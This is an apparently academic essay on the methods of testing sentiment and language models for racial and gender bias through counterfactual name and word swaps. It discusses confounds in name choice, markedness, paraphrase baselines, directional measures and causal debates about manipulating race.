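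The English results partly test whether more reviews alone increase bias. In English, moving from the multilingual to the zero-shot system mainly increases the number of reviews and keeps their language the same. Racial bias hardly changed, which suggests that more reviews alone need not increase it, but this may not hold for other languages.

Accuracy may again be part of the explanation. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues report an F1 score of 0.69 for the zero-shot system, the highest of any system, but they measured it on American reviews. The system may have been considerably less accurate in Japanese or Chinese, in which it had seen no labelled examples. If so, some of the added bias could be part of a general rise in errors, including the flips between very positive and very negative.

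### Compression and later training

Companies often use a distilled model, a smaller model trained to imitate a larger one, because it is cheaper to run. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues found that distillation reduced racial bias in the cross-lingual systems and gender bias in the monolingual ones, while lowering F1 by an average of one point. But it increased gender bias in the cross-lingual systems for German, Spanish and Chinese. The reductions, together with the stronger political differences in larger models, might suggest that smaller models are fairer, but the increases in gender bias are a clear exception. Distillation also changes how a model learns, so its effects may not come from size alone.

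Today's chatbots also go through a training stage that the systems in these comparisons did not. After pretraining, developers use reinforcement learning to make the chatbot more likely to give answers that a second program, the reward model, scores highly. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* found that this made answers more helpful but also increased the differences between answers to paired prompts that varied only in demographic details, partly because those details affected the reward model's scores. The researchers reduced the problem with a training objective that compares responses from both halves of a pair under the same prompt, and kept most of the gain in helpfulness.

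These were free-form answers, and the study found that tests with fixed answer options missed some of the failures. A sentiment label is a fixed option, so reinforcement learning could have a smaller effect on sentiment scores. Measuring that effect would take the same approach as the 2023 studies, with the counterfactual pairs run through one model before and after reinforcement learning.

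## What else changes when a name or group word is swapped?

A sentiment system receives words, not a person's gender or race, and those words have other features that can affect the score. Suppose the system's word list marks "joy", "grace" and "faith" as positive. A sentence about a woman called Joy will then score higher than the same sentence about a man called Jack. English names of this kind mostly belong to women, so sentences with female names could score higher on average than sentences with male names, even though the system contains no information about gender.

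The difference between the two scores is the edit effect. The attribute effect is the part of that difference that comes from the gender or race the words signal. In this example, the edit effect is positive and the attribute effect is zero. To find the attribute effect, a researcher has to know what else the edit changed.

### One attribute, many wordings

An instruction to change a person's gender in a text doesn't specify the wording. A researcher can swap the pronouns, replace "male" with "female", or choose another name. Yang and colleagues consider each of these a different version of the same compound treatment.

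The assumption that the choice of version makes no difference is called treatment variation irrelevance, a term that Yang and colleagues take from a 2009 paper by the epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele. Let V(a) be the set of wordings that express the value a, such as "woman". The assumption is that, in any given frame T,

R(T, v) = R(T, v′) for all v and v′ in V(a).

If this holds, the effect of gender in that frame has a single value, since subtracting any female wording's score from any male wording's score gives the same answer. If it fails, the same unit has more than one potential outcome under what looks like one treatment, as *Extending the sufficient component cause model* explains for medical exposures. Here are invented valence scores for "The conversation with [person] was irritating":

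| Wording | Man | Woman | Man minus woman |
|---|---|---|---|
| him / her | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 |
| the man / the woman | 0.27 | 0.31 | −0.04 |
| Adam / Amanda | 0.32 | 0.29 | +0.03 |

Swapping the pronouns doesn't change the score. When the nouns are swapped, the sentence about the man scores lower than the one about the woman, and when the names are swapped, it scores higher. More careful measurement wouldn't show which result is "the effect of gender", because each is correct for the wording used.

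Replacing a group label with a name can change how often a model makes errors. In *Obscured but Not Erased*, Pelosio, Batra and colleagues (2025) replaced labels such as "Indian family" with names, as in "Santhosh's family", in a set of questions about national stereotypes. Some of the questions gave too little information to choose between two people, so the right answer was "unknown". On these, GPT-4o's error rate with names was 68% of its rate with labels, and GPT-4o-mini's was 76%. The models were answering questions rather than scoring sentiment, and some of the errors may have had nothing to do with nationality. The error rates may have dropped because the models apply stereotypes less readily to named individuals, or because names are weaker signals of nationality. Pelosio and colleagues point out, for example, that Mohammed is now one of the most registered names in the UK.

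### What people infer from a name

The best evidence on what names signal comes from surveys that social scientists ran to check their résumé audits and similar experiments. In *How Black Are Lakisha and Jamal?*, Gaddis (2017) asked 7,881 Americans which race they associated with various first names. New York birth records supplied the race and education of the mothers who chose each name.

Names can match on race and differ greatly on class. In the records, 91.8% of children named DaQuan and 92.1% of those named Jabari had Black mothers. But only 12.8% of the mothers who chose DaQuan had any college education, compared with 56.8% of those who chose Jabari. Swapping a typical white name for DaQuan therefore changes both race and class, while swapping it for Jabari changes class much less.

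Respondents also recognized some Black names much more easily than others. They identified 91.8% of the names in the lowest quarter for mothers' education as Black, but only 59.5% of those in the highest quarter. Researchers who want the clearest signals of race will therefore tend to choose names associated with less education. This may affect the Equity Evaluation Corpus, because Kiritchenko and Mohammad took its names from a list of names chosen as strong signals of race. Not all of them are strong signals, though. The corpus includes Jasmine, but only 33% of the Jasmines in the New York records had Black mothers.

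Gaddis's survey measured perceptions of race, so it doesn't show whether people also infer class from names. *Racially Distinctive Names Signal Both Race/Ethnicity and Social Class* (Crabtree, Gaddis and colleagues, 2022) tested this in five surveys with 11,530 respondents in total and found that people infer both. Crabtree and colleagues acknowledge that some earlier researchers had concluded that names probably signal only race, or that any class signal doesn't influence the people in an experiment.

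Some evidence suggests that the class signal affects behavior. Landgrave and Weller (2021), in *Do Name-Based Treatments Violate Information Equivalence?*, combined a survey about names with an experiment in which they wrote to US state legislators. The names changed people's perceptions of minority status, class and migrant status. Signals of low class were related to legislators' reply rates even among names of the same racial group, so race alone can't account for the differences in replies.

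The term "information equivalence" in Landgrave and Weller's title comes from Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey (2018), in *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments*. Their main example is a survey that describes a country as "a democracy" or "not a democracy" and asks whether respondents would support attacking it. The label also changes where people think the country is. Democracies are more often European, so respondents who read "a democracy" are more likely to imagine a European country. Two versions of a text are information equivalent if they lead to the same background beliefs:

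B(Z = 1) = B(Z = 0),

where Z is the version of the text and B is what a reader believes about everything other than the attribute of interest. If the condition fails, Dafoe and colleagues show, the measured effect has no necessary relationship to the effect the researcher wants. It may even have the opposite sign.

They also offer a way to predict when it will fail. Readers who know roughly which attributes go together in the real world and reason from that knowledge will revise their beliefs about anything correlated with the new information. A reader who knew the New York figures would expect Jabari's mother to have gone to college and DaQuan's mother not to have. A language model learns from text that reflects many of the same correlations, so it may well pick up similar associations, though surveys of people can't establish that it does.

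Dafoe and colleagues recommend a placebo test, which measures the background beliefs directly. With a prompted language model, a researcher could ask for the likely age and education of each named person and compare the answers for the two lists. If the answers differ, the names aren't information equivalent for that model. Some doubt remains even if they match, because an association missing from the model's answers could still influence its sentiment scores.

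### Rare names and names in pieces

Names also differ in how often they appear in a model's training text, which a human reader would hardly notice. Wolfe and Caliskan (2021), in *Low Frequency Names Exhibit Bias and Overfitting in Contextualizing Language Models*, counted 3,757 American first names in copies or reconstructions of the text used to train four language models. In Wikipedia, the median white male name appeared 28,455 times and the median Black female name 1,566 times.

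A name's frequency affects how a language model represents it. The model has a fixed vocabulary of tokens and splits any word outside it into pieces. BERT represented 61.9% of the white male names as single tokens, but only 8.1% of the Black female ones. The share was 56.3% for Black male names and 30.8% for white female names, so it varied with gender as well as race. In a sentiment system built on BERT, swapping a white man's name for a Black woman's therefore often replaces one token with several.

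To test whether rarity makes a name seem more negative, Wolfe and Caliskan compared BERT's internal representation of each name with its representations of 25 pleasant and 25 unpleasant words. Among the non-white names, the rarer ones were closer to the unpleasant words, with a correlation of 0.49 between frequency and pleasantness. This suggests that part of an apparent racial difference could be a difference in frequency. But the correlation disappeared (−0.02) when they used shorter lists of eight words each, and in GPT-2 it was near zero with both sets of lists. These results also describe internal representations, and may not carry over to the scores of a finished sentiment system.

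In *Nichelle and Nancy*, An and Rudinger (2023) tried to separate the effect of the number of tokens in a name from that of demographic attributes. They chose 686 names, with up to 30 for each combination of race or ethnicity, gender and number of tokens. They inserted each name into multiple-choice questions about social situations and recorded which wrong answers a BERT model chose. With the name Nichelle, for example, the model chose 183 of 5,457 wrong answers containing the word "violent". They repeated this for hundreds of words to build a profile of error rates for each name.

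An and Rudinger then tried to predict from a name's profile which of two groups it belonged to. Their method was right nearly every time in most comparisons, while guessing would be right about half the time. It could separate Black from white female names when all of them were single tokens, and names with different numbers of tokens when race and gender were the same, so both race and the number of tokens seem to affect the model's answers. However, it could not distinguish single-token Asian male names from single-token Asian female names. The results were weaker for GPT-2 and RoBERTa, a later variant of BERT.

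This experiment is limited as evidence about sentiment because a small but very regular difference can make two groups easy to tell apart. Near-perfect separation therefore doesn't show that the effect is large or that it disadvantages either group. An and Rudinger also didn't match the names on frequency. In Wolfe and Caliskan's data, the correlation between a name's frequency and whether BERT represents it as a single token was 0.84, so some of the apparent effect of token count may be an effect of rarity.

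More recent evidence points to popularity rather than token count. When Bhetwal and colleagues had language models choose between two names, the chosen names had about as many tokens as the average name. They judged this from a chart and left token count out of their regression, which included gender, age, popularity and race together for five models. All five tended to choose the more popular name, four the older one, and only three the whiter one. A comparison of common white names with rarer Black names could therefore show a gap in some of these models even if race had no effect.

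A famous person can also affect how a model responds to their name. *You are grounded!* (Shwartz, Rudinger and Tafjord, 2020) found that language models' continuations of "Donald is a" were quite different from those for other names, and often more negative than average. Presumably many of the Donalds in the training text were Donald Trump.

These findings don't excuse a system that gives lower scores to texts with Black names. An and Rudinger point out that even if the number of tokens were the main cause, people with those names would still be treated unequally and bear the consequences. But the cause affects whether we can conclude that the system responds to race, and how to fix the problem. If the number of tokens is responsible, a developer might change the tokenizer, but that would do little about an association between Black people and anger in the training data.

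### Groups that usually go unmentioned

A test can avoid names by stating the group directly, as in "a Black cartoonist" and "a White cartoonist". But writers in English state some groups much more often than others. They tend to write "CEO" for a man and "female CEO" for a woman. Linguists call a group "marked" if writers usually state it and "unmarked" if they usually leave it out. In American text, white people and men are usually unmarked.

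Kohankhaki, Emerson and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Unstated Norms in Bias Analysis of Language Models*, found a surprising result that may come from this habit. They used three sets of template sentences with blanks for a racial group:

- sentences about culture and heritage, with positive, neutral and negative versions
- neutral definitions of occupations, such as what "a White cartoonist" does
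- short statements that present a person favorably, neutrally or unfavorably.

They filled the blanks with six groups: American Indian, Asian, African American, Hispanic, Pacific Islander and White. They then trained models from several families, from RoBERTa to Llama-3 and Mistral, to label sentences positive, neutral or negative. For each group they calculated the share of positive or neutral sentences that a model wrongly labelled negative. The group's gap is its own error rate minus the average over all six groups:

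d(X) = M(X) − M̄.

For example, if the error rate is 16% for White sentences and 10% for each of the other five groups, the average is 11%. The gap is then +5 points for White sentences and −1 point for each of the others.

On the heritage sentences, most models wrongly labelled text that said "White" as negative significantly more often than average, and all of them wrongly labelled it as positive less often than average. Some of the models showed a similar but smaller rise in negative errors for African Americans and Asians. The pattern was similar but weaker in the short statements. On the occupation sentences, only some models wrongly labelled White text as negative more often than average, but all of them wrongly labelled it as positive less often.

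Kohankhaki and colleagues doubt that these results show bias against white people, as the usual reading would suggest. They propose that "White" makes a sentence unusual, because writers seldom state that someone is white, and that the models make more mistakes on unusual text. To check whether the training for sentiment was responsible, they also prompted four models without that training. The results were noisier, and the models labelled only between 43% and 72% of the heritage sentences correctly, but White and African American text again tended to get more negative errors, so the cause is probably something the models learned in pretraining. They report that the developers of GPT-3 had also found generally lower sentiment in text linked to the White race, and had suggested that text with no stated race was a better guide to how the model treats white people.

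The explanation is still a hypothesis, as Kohankhaki and colleagues say. They compared the six stated groups with one another, not with the same sentences without a racial word, so the experiment doesn't show what adding "White" does. If rarity alone were responsible, negative errors should also have risen for Pacific Islanders, since "Pacific Islander cartoonist" is presumably a rare phrase too, but they report no similar rise. Writers who mention that people are white may often be discussing racism or racial conflict, which could have given the word negative associations. Under either explanation, the score for "a White cartoonist" is a poor guide to how the system treats cartoonists who happen to be white.

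Kohankhaki and colleagues see a small sign that newer models are less affected. The difference in negative errors between the highest and lowest groups, averaged over the three template sets, was 21 points for Llama-2 with 13 billion parameters and 2 points for Llama-3. But it was only 4 points for the smallest OPT model, which is older than both. Llama-3 was also the most accurate on the heritage sentences, and a model that makes few errors has less room for gaps between groups. Mistral's gap in wrongly positive labels was larger than those of several older models.

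### The German pair and the use of a third condition

Labeling both groups therefore makes the sentence about the majority unusual. A researcher can avoid this by leaving the majority unlabeled, but then only one of the two sentences mentions a group.

Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues usually did not name the majority group. In their German sentence "Das Gespräch mit ihm war irritierend" (the conversation with him was irritating), changing "ihm" to "dem Türken" (the Turk) identifies the person as Turkish, but it also replaces a pronoun with a noun phrase, adds a word, and mentions a nationality where there was none. Any of these changes could affect the score.

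The pair is still worth testing if German writers call one person "him" and another "the Turk", because the two sentences then resemble what a system will process. But the pair can't show that the system reacts to Turks in particular. The German baseline that changed its label from very positive to very negative when an immigrant group appeared might have done the same for any noun in that position.

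Adding more conditions can help to separate these explanations. Here are invented average scores on the five-point scale:

| Person mentioned | Average score |
|---|---|
| ihm (him) | 3.0 |
| dem Nachbarn (the neighbor) | 2.8 |
| dem Schweden (the Swede) | 2.7 |
| dem Türken (the Turk) | 2.6 |

The scores for the original pair differ by 0.4. Replacing the pronoun with a neutral noun accounts for 0.2 of this, and making that noun a foreign nationality adds another 0.1. Only the remaining 0.1 comes from naming Turks rather than Swedes.

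The test needs both the neighbor and the Swede. If the researcher had only the Swede, a system that lowered the score equally for all foreigners would appear unbiased, because the Swede and the Turk would get the same score. With only the neighbor, the researcher couldn't tell whether the remaining 0.2 was specific to Turks or applied to foreigners in general. The result also depends on which comparison word is used. People complain about their neighbors, so "neighbor" may have negative associations of its own, and "colleague" might divide the 0.4 differently.

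The common adjectives in the disability test by Narayanan Venkit and colleagues served the same purpose.

Another solution is to leave the sentences unedited and identify people's group membership from self-reports or other data attached to the text. Kohankhaki and colleagues favor this because it adds no unnatural words. But without the counterfactual pair, the researcher faces the confounding that the edit was meant to remove.

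### Matching names and varying the wording

One remedy for names is to choose many per group and match the lists on frequency, class, age and number of tokens. An and Rudinger's 686 names show that American first names can be matched on token count. This matching has to be redone for each model because token counts vary. "Nancy", for example, is one token in BERT and two in GPT-2. Matching on frequency is harder because most developers don't publish their training text. Wolfe and Caliskan had to rely partly on reconstructions of it.

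Matching on class has a less obvious cost. Black names associated with more education are closer in class to typical white names, but people recognize them as Black less often. Suppose that a system lowers its score by 0.05 whenever it treats a person as Black, that it recognizes names about as well as Gaddis's respondents did, and that it never takes a white name for a Black one. The average effect will be

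0.92 × 0.05 = 0.046

with the names associated with the least education, but only

0.60 × 0.05 = 0.030

with those associated with the most. A smaller difference after matching could therefore mean that class explained part of the original gap, or only that the new names are weaker signals of race. To tell these apart, the researcher has to check how well the system can identify race from each name. Dividing the measured difference by the recognition rate then recovers the 0.05, but only if the name affects the score through race alone.

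Another approach is to hold class and age constant by stating them, as in "my 40-year-old colleague Jabari, a teacher". Dafoe and colleagues tested this kind of approach on people and found that it evened out their beliefs about the stated details and closely related ones, but not about other details. Asking people to consider the scenario in the abstract didn't work. Extra details can't help with a classifier that adds up a weight for each word, because they don't change the name's weight.

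Researchers can also express the same attribute in several ways. Yang and colleagues list three options from causal inference for a treatment with several versions. Researchers can specify the treatment so precisely that only one version is left, which works well for pronouns. They can test many versions and show that the effect is stable. Or they can define a meaningful average over versions. Yang and colleagues follow a form of the third option when they compare demographic edits with harmless rewordings.

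Agreement between wordings is good evidence only if they don't share a confound. Suppose Turkish names, the word "Türke" and the phrase "from Turkey" are all less common in a model's training text than their counterparts. All three could then lower the score because they are rare, and the researcher would find a stable effect that wasn't due to nationality. Including wordings with different weaknesses, such as a common name and a rare label, would help.

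An average over wordings can also mislead when the wordings give different results. In the invented table for the irritating conversation, the three gender differences were 0, −0.04 and +0.03, which average about −0.003. A researcher who reported only that average would conclude that gender hardly matters, although two of the three wordings changed the score by about ten times as much. The average also depends on how much weight each wording gets, and a company whose customers mostly use first names would want a different weighting from one whose customers mostly use pronouns. Reporting the difference for each wording separately is more informative.

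## Would a harmless rewording have moved the score as much?

A sentiment system may change its output after almost any edit. If replacing "conversation" with "chat" moves a score as much as replacing "boy" with "girl", the second change is weak evidence of gender bias. Some researchers have checked for this by rewording both sentences of a pair to see whether the gap between their scores remains. Others have reworded a sentence without changing the person it describes, then compared the effect on the output with that of the demographic edit.

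### Rewording the templates

*Quantifying Social Biases Using Templates is Unreliable* took the first approach. The researchers wrote 40 new versions of the seven Equity Evaluation Corpus templates that contain an emotion word. For example, "The situation makes [person] feel [emotion word]" became "[Person] is feeling [emotion word] due to the situation". A small group of language-processing experts reviewed the new versions by majority vote. The researchers then scored the sentences with one model, a version of RoBERTa fine-tuned on about 1,200 tweets, and ran a paired t-test for each template.

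With six of the seven original templates, the model gave significantly higher scores to sentences about men. With the seventh, "I made [person] feel [emotion word]", it showed no significant difference. Thirteen of the 40 rewordings changed the result. Nine removed a significant difference, three introduced one, and one reversed the direction, so that sentences about women scored higher.

The direction of the difference was more consistent than its significance. Of the 29 rewordings with a significant difference, 28 favored men. A result can also lose significance when the difference shrinks only slightly, and for sentiment the study reports whether differences were significant but not how large they were. Some templates were more sensitive to rewording than others. None of the six rewordings of "[Person] told us all about the recent [emotion word] events" changed whether the difference was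 significant, while three of the six rewordings of "The conversation with [person] was [emotion word]" lost significance.

Some of the new versions also changed more than the phrasing. Several added an exclamation mark or the word "quite". One turned "[Person] feels [emotion word]" into "[Person] is dealing with a [emotion word] situation", which needs a different kind of emotion word. These results come from one small model, but they show that a verdict based on one template can depend on its wording.

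### The paraphrase baseline

Rewording both halves of a pair shows whether a gap is stable, but not whether it is large compared with the system's response to other edits. To measure that, Yang and colleagues make two versions of each text, one with the demographic edit and one with a harmless paraphrase, and compare how much each edit changes the model's output. The effect of the paraphrases is the baseline, which shows how much change to expect from any edit.

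Yang and colleagues swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions for which gender was clinically irrelevant. A model with 8 billion parameters gave a different answer to 14.9% of the questions after the swap. When GPT-5.2 reworded one sentence of each question instead, the model changed 14.1% of its answers, which was not a statistically significant difference. Someone who saw only the first figure might have concluded that one diagnosis in seven depended on the patient's gender. A 70-billion-parameter model changed fewer answers overall, but the gender swap changed 7.4% of them and the paraphrase 6.0%, a small but statistically significant difference.

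A fair baseline has to change about as much text as the demographic edit does. Yang and colleagues showed this by paraphrasing 100 patient descriptions at five levels, from 5% to 60% of the tokens. The share of changed answers about whether the patient could manage at home rose from 6% at the lowest level to 14% at the highest. They therefore measured the share of tokens that each demographic edit changed and asked GPT-5.2 for a paraphrase within half a percentage point of that share, allowing up to 50 attempts. In one 58-token description, the gender swap changed one token, as did the paraphrase, which turned a "somewhat intense ache" into a "fairly intense ache".

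This matching worked well for the gender edits in the patient descriptions, where 98% of the paraphrases met the target. For edits that changed more than a fifth of the tokens, only 22% did. Every paraphrase that missed the target changed too little text, which made the baseline easier to exceed.

Yang and colleagues then compare the two kinds of edit with two kinds of test. The per-pair tests use the model's probabilities. Let P be its probabilities for the possible answers before an edit, Q its probabilities afterwards, and M the average of P and Q. One measure of the distance between P and Q is the Jensen-Shannon divergence,

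JSD(P, Q) = ½ Σ P(k) log₂(P(k)/M(k)) + ½ Σ Q(k) log₂(Q(k)/M(k)),

where k runs over the possible answers. It is 0 if the probabilities stay the same, and its maximum is 1.

Suppose a sentiment model gives "negative" a probability of 0.60 for a sentence about a boy, 0.70 for the same sentence about a girl, and 0.65 for a paraphrase that keeps the boy. The divergence from the original is about 0.008 for the gender swap and 0.002 for the paraphrase, so this text contributes a difference of 0.006. A one-sided paired t-test checks whether the average difference across all texts is above zero. A flip rate would not count either change, because the most probable label is "negative" in all three versions.

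The aggregate tests use a single number for the whole dataset, such as the flip rate. To estimate its uncertainty, Yang and colleagues draw texts at random from the dataset, allowing repeats, until the sample is as large as the dataset. They recalculate the flip rates for the demographic edit and the harmless rewording, and repeat this 1,000 times. If the demographic edit has the higher flip rate in nearly every sample, the difference is statistically significant. In simulations, the per-pair tests detected moderate effects that the aggregate tests usually missed.

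### Results on medical and other decisions

Yang and colleagues applied the paraphrase baseline to MedPerturb, a dataset that earlier researchers had used to argue that language models respond to a patient's gender and style of writing. They gave two Llama 3.1 models 100 patient descriptions and asked three yes-or-no questions about each, such as whether the patient should visit a clinic. They tested four edits: swapping the gender, removing it, adding uncertain language such as "maybe", and adding colorful language such as exclamations. They compared each edit with the baseline on five measures of change, for a total of 120 tests (4 edits × 3 questions × 5 measures × 2 models).

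After correction for multiple testing, only 5 of the 120 tests were significant, all of them for colorful language on the smaller model. These five results need some caution because some of the paraphrases for this edit were much shorter than their target length. None of the gender tests was significant. Yang and colleagues also tried a simpler baseline, adding the sentence "A family member came with me to the appointment" to the start of the description. The gender edits did not have a larger effect than this addition either.

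They found a similar result with DiscrimEval, a set of scenarios in which a model makes a yes-or-no decision about a person. In 70 of these scenarios, they compared a 60-year-old white man with 14 alternatives, each differing in gender, race or age. On the larger model, changing the man's race to Black raised the log-odds of "yes" (the logarithm of the probability of "yes" divided by the probability of "no") by 1.00 on average. An increase of 1 would turn a 50% chance of "yes" into 73%. But none of the 14 comparisons significantly exceeded the paraphrase baseline on any of the five measures, for either model.

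However, none of those measures shows whether an edit makes "yes" more or less likely. Paraphrases that raise the log-odds by 1 in half of the scenarios and lower them by 1 in the rest could look much the same on these measures as a change of race that raises the log-odds by 1 every time. The DiscrimEval result therefore doesn't rule out a consistent preference. Testing whether the average signed shift differs from zero would have checked for one more directly.

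### Controls and a directional effect

Yang and colleagues checked whether their paraphrase baseline was too strict for any edit to exceed, using edits whose effects they could predict. As a positive control, they swapped the patient's gender and asked, "Is this patient male?" The smaller model changed its answer in 87% of cases and the larger one in 96%, which was 84 and 96 percentage points above the baseline. As a negative control, they asked the same question after adding one year to the patient's age. On the smaller model, four of the five measures showed no significant effect, and the p-value for the fifth was just under 0.05.

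An effect that changes nearly every answer is easy to detect, so the positive control says little about subtle biases. A study of biographies provides a harder test. Yang and colleagues gave two Qwen3 models 4,472 biographies of professors and nurses and asked for each person's profession. They expected the models to associate men with the higher-status job, and estimated the size of this association with the regression

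Δᵢ = β dᵢ + εᵢ.

Here Δᵢ is the log-odds of "professor" for the gender-swapped biography minus the log-odds for a paraphrase, and εᵢ is the remaining variation. The variable dᵢ is +1 if the swap turns a man into a woman and −1 if it turns a woman into a man. Because dᵢ is always +1 or −1, the estimate of β is the average of dᵢΔᵢ, a signed mean difference.

In both models, changing a man to a woman lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about 0.5, as the stereotype would predict. If "professor" had a 50% chance before the change, it would have a 38% chance afterward. But few biographies were that evenly balanced. The log-odds had a standard deviation of roughly 15 to 20, so a shift of 0.5 rarely changed the answer, and the flip rate was less than one percentage point above the baseline. On a separate set of 1,724 biographies, the smaller model's flip rate was no longer significantly above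 the baseline, but the directional effect was still clear.

### Equal flip rates, different directions

Two edits can have the same flip rate even if only one of them puts a group at a disadvantage. Suppose a sentiment system labels 1,000 sentences about men as positive or negative. A researcher changes the men to women and, separately, rewords the original sentences. The signed mean difference for each edit is the average score after the edit minus the average score before it, counting positive labels as 1 and negative labels as 0.

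| Edit | Positive to negative | Negative to positive | Flip rate | Signed mean difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Man to woman | 120 | 30 | 15% | −0.09 |
| Harmless rewording | 75 | 75 | 15% | 0 |

The gender swap does not flip labels unusually often, but changing a man to a woman makes the label worse in 120 cases and better in 30. If each flip were independent and equally likely to go either way, a split this uneven would almost never happen.

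Measures that ignore the direction of a score change can miss a small, consistent effect. Suppose harmless rewordings shift the score by random amounts with mean zero and standard deviation σ, and a gender swap causes the same kind of random shifts plus a constant shift δ. The average squared change is then σ² for the rewordings and σ² + δ² for the gender swap. If δ is 0.3σ, the average squared change is only 9% larger for the gender swap. With 1,000 pairs of each kind and normally distributed shifts, that difference is about 1.4 times its standard error, which is not significant. But the mean signed change for the gender swap is 0.3σ with a standard error of σ/√1000, so it is more than nine standard errors from zero.

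Averaging removes these random shifts only if they vary from pair to pair. It can't remove a quirk in how the system treats the word "girl", because that quirk recurs in every pair. Yang and colleagues' paraphrases differ from text to text, so their quirks are more likely to cancel out. A consistent shift in one direction is therefore good evidence that the edit has a systematic effect, but that effect could come from the particular word rather than from gender.

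Harmless edits can also shift scores in a consistent direction. Yang and colleagues repeated an earlier test in which GPT-2 Large decided whether to give patients pain treatment. Five of 28 comparisons between groups defined by race and gender were significant. However, adding "This patient record has been reviewed", which has nothing to do with race, also significantly shifted the average probability of refusing treatment for all eight groups. The test used signed differences, so random changes in both directions would have cancelled out.

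A better comparison for a repeated one-word swap would be a set of harmless one-word swaps, each repeated across the same sentences. Suppose the mean signed score changes for 20 of these, such as "conversation" to "discussion", averaged zero with a standard deviation of 0.04. The −0.09 in the table would then be a little over two standard deviations from zero, which is suggestive but not conclusive. If the standard deviation were 0.01, −0.09 would be far outside the usual range.

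One test in *Beyond Single-Attribute Auditing* compared inserting "White" or "Black" with inserting a single harmless word, "standing". Across five models doing a multiple-choice task, "Black" raised F1 scores by 0.102 on average and "White" raised them by 0.025, while "standing" lowered them by 0.008. Merely adding a word therefore doesn't explain the effect of "Black". But nearly all of that effect came from three of the five models, and one control word can't show how much the effects of harmless words vary.

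For names, a natural harmless edit is to use another name from the same group. Young and Matthews include this in their study of emergency patients, for example by changing Keisha to Aaliyah. *Counter-GAP* (2023), a test of how models work out whom a pronoun refers to, builds the comparison into its measure of bias:

ΔI = I_across − I_within,

where I_across is a model's inconsistency when the gender changes and I_within is its inconsistency when the gender stays the same. The Equity Evaluation Corpus would allow a similar calculation for sentiment without any new sentences. Each of its four lists of names gives 45 same-group pairs in every frame.

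### The nearest evidence on sentiment

Yang and colleagues' tasks covered medical questions, yes-or-no decisions and occupations. No published study seems to have applied their matched baseline to a sentiment system, so it is unclear how many of the differences found in sentiment tests would exceed it.

Older results suggest that the baseline could be high. Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, tested five sentiment systems, including services from Microsoft, Google and Amazon. Replacing neutral words in tweets with other neutral words changed the label in 9.4% to 16.2% of cases, depending on the system. Replacing people's names changed it in 2.4% to 15.1% of cases, and in all five systems it did so less often than replacing neutral words.

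In their examples of name changes, Ribeiro and colleagues swap names of the same gender, such as Sharon and Erin. Their figures for names are therefore closer to a baseline than to a measure of gender bias. One system changed its label in 15.1% of cases. If it changed its label about as often when men's names were swapped for women's, that would be no evidence that gender matters.

*Test It Before You Trust It* (Racharak, Ragkhitwetsagul and colleagues, 2025) compared synonym edits with demographic edits on two newer models, but used only 50 chat messages. When the prompt contained no worked examples, GPT-4o changed its label for 8 messages after a synonym edit and for 7 after a demographic edit. For Gemini 2.0 Flash, the counts were 8 and 5. Differences this small could easily be due to chance, and the two kinds of edit may not have changed the same amount of text.

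In one example, the label changed from negative to neutral when "The traffic is heavy" became "She thinks the traffic is heavy". Racharak and colleagues suggest that this may reflect gender stereotyping. But the edit also added the word "thinks", which turns a complaint into a report of someone else's opinion. Comparing this with "He thinks the traffic is heavy" would show whether "she" made any difference.

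### When an edit fails to exceed the baseline

If the paraphrases alter the meaning of the texts, the baseline will be too high and the test too strict. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this problem in medical descriptions, where a small change of wording can shift the emphasis. It is probably worse in sentiment analysis, because near-synonyms often differ in the sentiment that the system is meant to measure. In the study by Racharak and colleagues, GPT-4o labelled "I'm really hungry" neutral but "I'm really starving" negative. They count this as an error, but the second sentence expresses a stronger complaint.

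A baseline of harmless rewordings should keep the emotion words unchanged, and people should check that each paraphrase should get the same score as the original. Short templates make this difficult. In "The conversation with that boy was irritating", there is little to reword apart from "conversation". Longer texts offer more choice, and a one-word paraphrase is less likely to change their overall tone.

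Small samples can also hide an effect. In the medical exam questions, the 8-billion-parameter model's flip rate was 0.8 percentage points higher for the gender swap than for the paraphrase. The reported p-value of 0.272 implies a standard error of about 1.3 points, so the data are compatible with anything from about 2 points fewer flips than the paraphrase to about 3 points more. The test on patient descriptions had even less power. On one of its three questions, the smaller Llama model answered "yes" for 99 of the 100 original descriptions.

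A demographic edit can have an effect even if it exactly ties with the baseline. The model changed 14.9% of its answers when the patient's gender changed, although gender was irrelevant to the questions. A tie would suggest that other irrelevant edits change its answers about as often. If a developer found the same in a sentiment system, and the changes had no consistent direction, reducing the system's sensitivity to wording in general would probably help more than targeting gender alone.

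## Can race or gender be changed on its own at all?

Controls and baselines help separate the effect of gender or race from the effects of an edit's other features, but only if gender or race has an effect that can be separated. Statisticians, legal scholars and philosophers have long argued about whether it does, mostly in the context of hiring and policing, and their arguments are also relevant to sentences about boys and girls.

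### No causation without manipulation

Holland limits causes to things that could, in principle, be treatments in an experiment. The experiment doesn't have to be practical or ethical, only imaginable. By this rule, a student's schooling can be a cause of a test score, but race or gender cannot.

Holland and Rubin summed up their rule for causal claims as "no causation without manipulation". Holland illustrates it with three explanations of why a woman did well on an exam. If the explanation is that her teacher coached her, we can compare her result with the one she would have had without coaching. If it is that she studied, the case is less clear, because an experimenter can't simply impose studying on someone. If it is that she is a woman, Holland sees no causal claim, only the statement that women did better than men. Changing her gender would make her a different unit, so she has no result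 as a man to compare with her own.

Kohler-Hausmann (2019) argues in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking* that we cannot imagine changing an adult's race and leaving everything else about the person as it was. Race influences much of a person's life from birth, including education, speech and dress.

According to Weinberger (2023), in *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination*, what matters is whether race can vary independently of a person's other properties, not whether someone of a different race would still be the same person. Even if a manipulation of race is possible, it might not be the right one for detecting discrimination. Weinberger discusses an imagined experiment that changes a child's race by altering its genes before birth. That child would lead a different life and might never apply for the job in question, so the experiment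 wouldn't show whether the employer discriminated.

A counterfactual test of a sentiment system avoids these problems because it changes sentences rather than people. But it measures the effect of changing a word. To call that an effect of gender, a researcher needs to explain how the word is connected to gender.

### Perceptions and bundles

Greiner and Rubin (2011), in *Causal Effects of Perceived Immutable Characteristics*, shift attention from people's actual traits to perceptions of them. A researcher can't change an applicant's race but can change what an employer believes about it. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024), in *What is perceived when race is perceived and why it matters*, call this the predominant view in the causal inference literature.

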